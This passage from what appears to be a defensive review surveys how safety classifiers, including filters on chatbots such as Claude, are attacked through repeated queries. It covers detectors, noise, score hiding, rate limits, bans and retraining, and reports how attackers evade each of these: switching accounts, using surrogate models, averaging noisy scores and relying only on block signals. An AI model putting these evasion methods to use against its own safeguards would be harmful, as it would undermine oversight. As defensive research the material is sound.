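Chen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with two targeted attacks that use only the classifier's output labels. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, but only if the attacker kept opening accounts. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and set off the detector 288 times, while NES needed 325,200 and set it off 6,377 times. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, which is almost as early as possible because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for its comparison. When they disguised the NES queries to look less alike, the attack still caused at least a hundred detections on average.

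*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with those of all users, so opening a new account doesn't help the attacker. It reduces every picture to 50 short codes computed from small stretches of pixels, and rejects a query if more than 25 of its codes match those of any earlier picture. The researchers tested five attacks, none of them a swarm attack, on four image collections. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within two to seven queries, although the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48 to detect. With rejection switched on, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

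Li and colleagues also ran Chen and colleagues' detector against an attacker who switched to another account after each ban. The detector flagged less than 2% of the queries, and 78% to 100% of the attacks succeeded. The share was low because the detector clears its record after each detection and then has to collect another 50 queries. The two tests therefore measure different things. Chen and colleagues' defense makes the attacker pay for new accounts, which works only if accounts are expensive.

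Both systems were set to raise false alarms on at most about 0.1% of honest queries, but the honest queries in these tests were unrelated pictures from a standard collection. At that rate, a customer who sends 1,000 pictures a day would get about one false alarm daily, which is tolerable if the provider only rejects the flagged query but not if it closes the account. Customers who send similar pictures for innocent reasons would get many more. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical. Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2021), in *PredCoin*, object that nobody has shown that ordinary users don't send similar queries. The objection is even stronger for chatbots, whose users routinely reword a request or ask for another answer. Li and colleagues designed Blacklight for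 images and left language to future work.

These defences have also done badly against attackers who adapt. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) re-evaluated four of them, including Blacklight, and raised the attack success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. Blacklight's perfect score is therefore good evidence that it stops standard attacks, but not that it stops a determined attacker.

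A surrogate model weakens detection further, because the attacker searches on their own copy, where the defender can't see the queries. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such attacks and suggest combining it with a classifier trained to resist them. Even an attack that ends with queries to the target may be too short to notice. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, half the images needed no more than 12 queries, too few to trigger a detector that requires 50. The defender may have a better chance of detecting the attacker while the surrogate is still being built. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) notes that researchers have proposed similar detectors against people who copy a model by querying it, since those queries also tend to resemble one another.

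A defender can also check how close queries are to the decision boundary, instead of how similar they are to each other. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* describes a method that flags accounts with many queries on which the classifier's two highest confidences are almost equal. Such queries lie near the boundary, where label-only attacks make most of their queries. The defender can use this method even while hiding the scores from users. The drawback is that an attacker who has reached the boundary has probably almost succeeded.

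### Hiding or rounding the scores

If a provider returns only labels, a swarm attack can't compare candidates by score to guide its search. This doesn't affect people who chat with an AI system, since they never see the filter's scores. Customers of a moderation service lose more, because they may want the scores to set their own threshold or to send uncertain cases to a person.

As a compromise, the defender can round the scores, which hides small improvements from the attacker. Suppose the classifier in the two-feature example rounds its scores to one decimal place. The first two rounds of the attack go as before, and the swarm's best score is 0.628, which the attacker sees as 0.6. In the third round, the particles' true scores are 0.565, 0.553 and 0.553. All three are better, but they also round to 0.6, so the attacker doesn't update the swarm's best position. In the fourth round, the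 old best position pulls all three particles back, and each ends up further from the threshold than it was. With exact scores, one of them would have crossed it.

Rounding scores can't stop an attack that doesn't need them. Debenedetti and colleagues evaded a commercial nudity detector that returned only a grade from 1 to 5, and their attack used only whether the grade was at least 4. UK AISI's attack on two deployed safeguards also worked using only whether each query was blocked.

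A provider can also make the classifier's decision harder to see. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a system that can respond to a suspicious request by adding instructions that change how Claude answers. An attacker who gets an ordinary-looking answer may not realise that a classifier has flagged the request. Honest users may not realise it either, and may blame the model for a poor answer caused by a false alarm. Li and colleagues considered returning misleading answers in Blacklight but chose plain rejection, partly because misleading an attacker takes more computation and record-keeping.

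### Noise and misleading scores

If the classifier adds a little random noise to each input before scoring it, the same picture gets a slightly different score each time. This misleads an attacker's search in the same way as a generator's randomness. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) proposes this as an alternative to retraining that takes little compute, but cautions that a lot of noise makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs.

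*Random Logit Scaling* multiplies the classifier's raw class scores, or logits, by a new random number for every query and leaves the input unchanged. If a two-label classifier has a true confidence of 0.8, multiplying its logits by 0.5 lowers the confidence to 0.67, and multiplying them by 3 raises it to 0.98. The label never changes, so accuracy doesn't suffer, but the confidence becomes unreliable.

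An attacker can counter randomness by sending each candidate several times and averaging the scores. If the noise is independent, averaging n scores shrinks it by a factor of √n, so ten repeats cut it to about a third. *Random Logit Scaling* reports how this affects Square Attack on CIFAR-10, as shown in the table. Calibration error, the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, was 2.7% without a defence.

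| Defence | Accuracy lost | Calibration error | Attack success, 1 query per candidate | Attack success, 10 queries per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise on the input | 0.8 points | 3.0% | 56.8% | 82.7% |
| Stronger noise on the input | 3.4 points | 4.5% | 57.0% | 74.2% |
| Noise on the logits | 0.4 points | 2.6% | 56.5% | 69.9% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | none | 4.0% | 40.5% | 55.5% |

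Averaging clearly weakens all four defences, though random scaling holds up best. But it also requires many more queries. Against weak input noise, successful attacks took an average of 48 queries without averaging and 1,829 with it. Square Attack starts from the original picture, so the classifier flags most of these queries. Noise is a weak defence by itself, but under the ten-flag rule it would raise the number of accounts the attacker needs per picture from at most 5 to as many as 183. The repeated queries are also identical, so a similarity check can easily spot them.

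Another approach is to distort the scores to steer the search in the wrong direction. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) does this with small changes that also adjust the confidence to be more accurate. In the tests in *Random Logit Scaling*, it was the only defence that clearly reduced calibration error, from 2.7% to 2.2%. But its distortion follows a fixed pattern, which an attacker can work around. Adapting Square Attack to this pattern raised its success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, although the average number of queries also rose, from 115 to 2,946.

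Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, choose the distortion by calculating which scores would mislead the attacker most. On CIFAR-10, their defence reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% without changing any labels. On ImageNet, the better of two attacks adapted to the defences succeeded 30.1% of the time against their defence, 36.2% against random scaling and 40.5% against *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*. The advantage is modest, and all these attacks stopped at 1,000 queries per picture.

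The drawback of Javeri and colleagues' defence is that it distorts the scores the most. Its changes to all class confidences add up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scaling. This exceeds the defence's own limit of 0.5, possibly because it rescales the scores after choosing them. Such distortion would be a problem for a doctor who relies on a classifier's confidence.

Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Gap*, apply defences such as noise only to low-confidence inputs, so that they affect honest users less. Query attacks have to send such inputs, while the classifier is confident about many honest ones. For an output filter, the benefit would be smallest where it is most needed, because the filter is often unsure about harmless answers on subjects such as chemistry.

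Defences that change only the scores do not affect an attacker who uses only labels. PredCoin therefore sometimes gives a false label. A second network flags queries that look like part of an attack, and the system answers these with the second most likely label half of the time. Guo and colleagues report that the second network is right at least 97% of the time. If it wrongly flags 3% of honest queries and half of those get a false label, accuracy falls by at most 1.5 points.

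That is a small loss for a classifier that names objects. An output filter has only two labels, so a false label on a harmful output means releasing it. The operator would have to randomise in one direction only, by blocking some outputs that should pass, and accept those false alarms.

### Rate limits and closed accounts

A rate limit slows the search without changing the classifier's answers. It raises the base cost c₀, so it most hinders attacks that need many queries. At 2,400 queries a day, the ordinary HopSkipJump attack would finish in less than a day, but the variant that triggers fewer flags but needs 1.1 million queries would take about 470 days. The attacker could split the queries among many accounts, but the variant was meant to reduce the number of accounts needed. Rate limits and account sanctions therefore reinforce each other.

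The evidence for rate limits here is arithmetic, not a controlled test. A related estimate concerns Blacklight, which deletes its records once a day to save space. An attacker could try to wait for each deletion before continuing, but Feng and colleagues report Li and colleagues' estimate that even the fastest successful attack would then take about three years.

A rate limit does almost nothing against attacks prepared on a surrogate model. It affects honest customers only if they send a lot of material, but those who do may be the provider's biggest customers, and exempting them gives attackers a reason to pose as big customers.

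Closing an attacker's account ends the search only if the attacker can't open another account. Chen and colleagues assume that each account requires something the attacker must obtain, such as a credit card or phone number. Li and colleagues expect attackers to have many accounts and addresses, and point out that a ban also makes each false alarm more serious. If a filter blocks 1% of a user's harmless requests, that user would collect ten flags in 1,000 requests. At the refusal rate of 0.05% that Anthropic measured for its newest filter, ten flags would take 20,000 requests on average, even if every refusal was a mistake. But some users trigger more false alarms than others, and a chemistry teacher would reach the limit much sooner. Graduated penalties like Meta's reduce the harm, since a wrongly accused user loses access for a day but keeps the account.

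If a provider closes an account immediately after the query that exposed the attack, the attacker learns which query that was. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before closing it. The attacker gets a few more answers but learns less about the detector.

### Reviewing logs and retraining

A filter has to decide within moments, usually about one exchange, while a later review can take more time and look at everything an account has sent. Anthropic says it runs classifiers in real time and uses more powerful ones offline to find possible jailbreaks and jailbreak attempts. *Building safeguards for Claude* adds that the company investigates patterns of violations and may act against the account. Someone whose requests each look only slightly suspicious could therefore still stand out over a few weeks.

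Log review doesn't interrupt a search while it is running. If the attacker wanted a single piece of information and has already obtained it, closing the account doesn't take it back. Log review is more useful against a method that works on many questions, because the provider may discover the method before the attacker has finished a long project. It also lets the provider read the outputs the filter blocked, which the attacker can't see.

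Reviewing queries for signs of an attack reduces honest users' privacy. ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, a commentary on Anthropic's usage policy, notes that the company may throttle, suspend or terminate access, and warns that conversations with Claude are not private from Anthropic. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well such reviews work, and UK AISI's test doesn't help because its accounts were exempt from bans.

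A provider can train the next version of the filter on the failures it finds. Retraining makes a successful attack harder to reuse and can also disrupt a search in progress. A swarm uses its best recorded scores to guide its search, and these become unreliable when the classifier changes. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the company updates its classifiers based on how people use its models and pays outsiders who report weaknesses in them.

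The tests of retraining described earlier had mixed results. *Random Logit Scaling* lists drawbacks of retraining, including the computation it requires, lower accuracy on ordinary inputs and the risk that the classifier learns little beyond the particular attacks it has seen. Combining retraining with another defence can help. In *Random Noise Defense*, adding noise to a classifier already trained on adversarial examples raised its accuracy under Square Attack by up to 23.1%.

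Retraining also depends on someone noticing the failure. When an attacker searches against the live filter, defenders can follow the flagged queries to the one that passed, but an attack prepared on a surrogate may arrive as a single unflagged query that looks like ordinary traffic.
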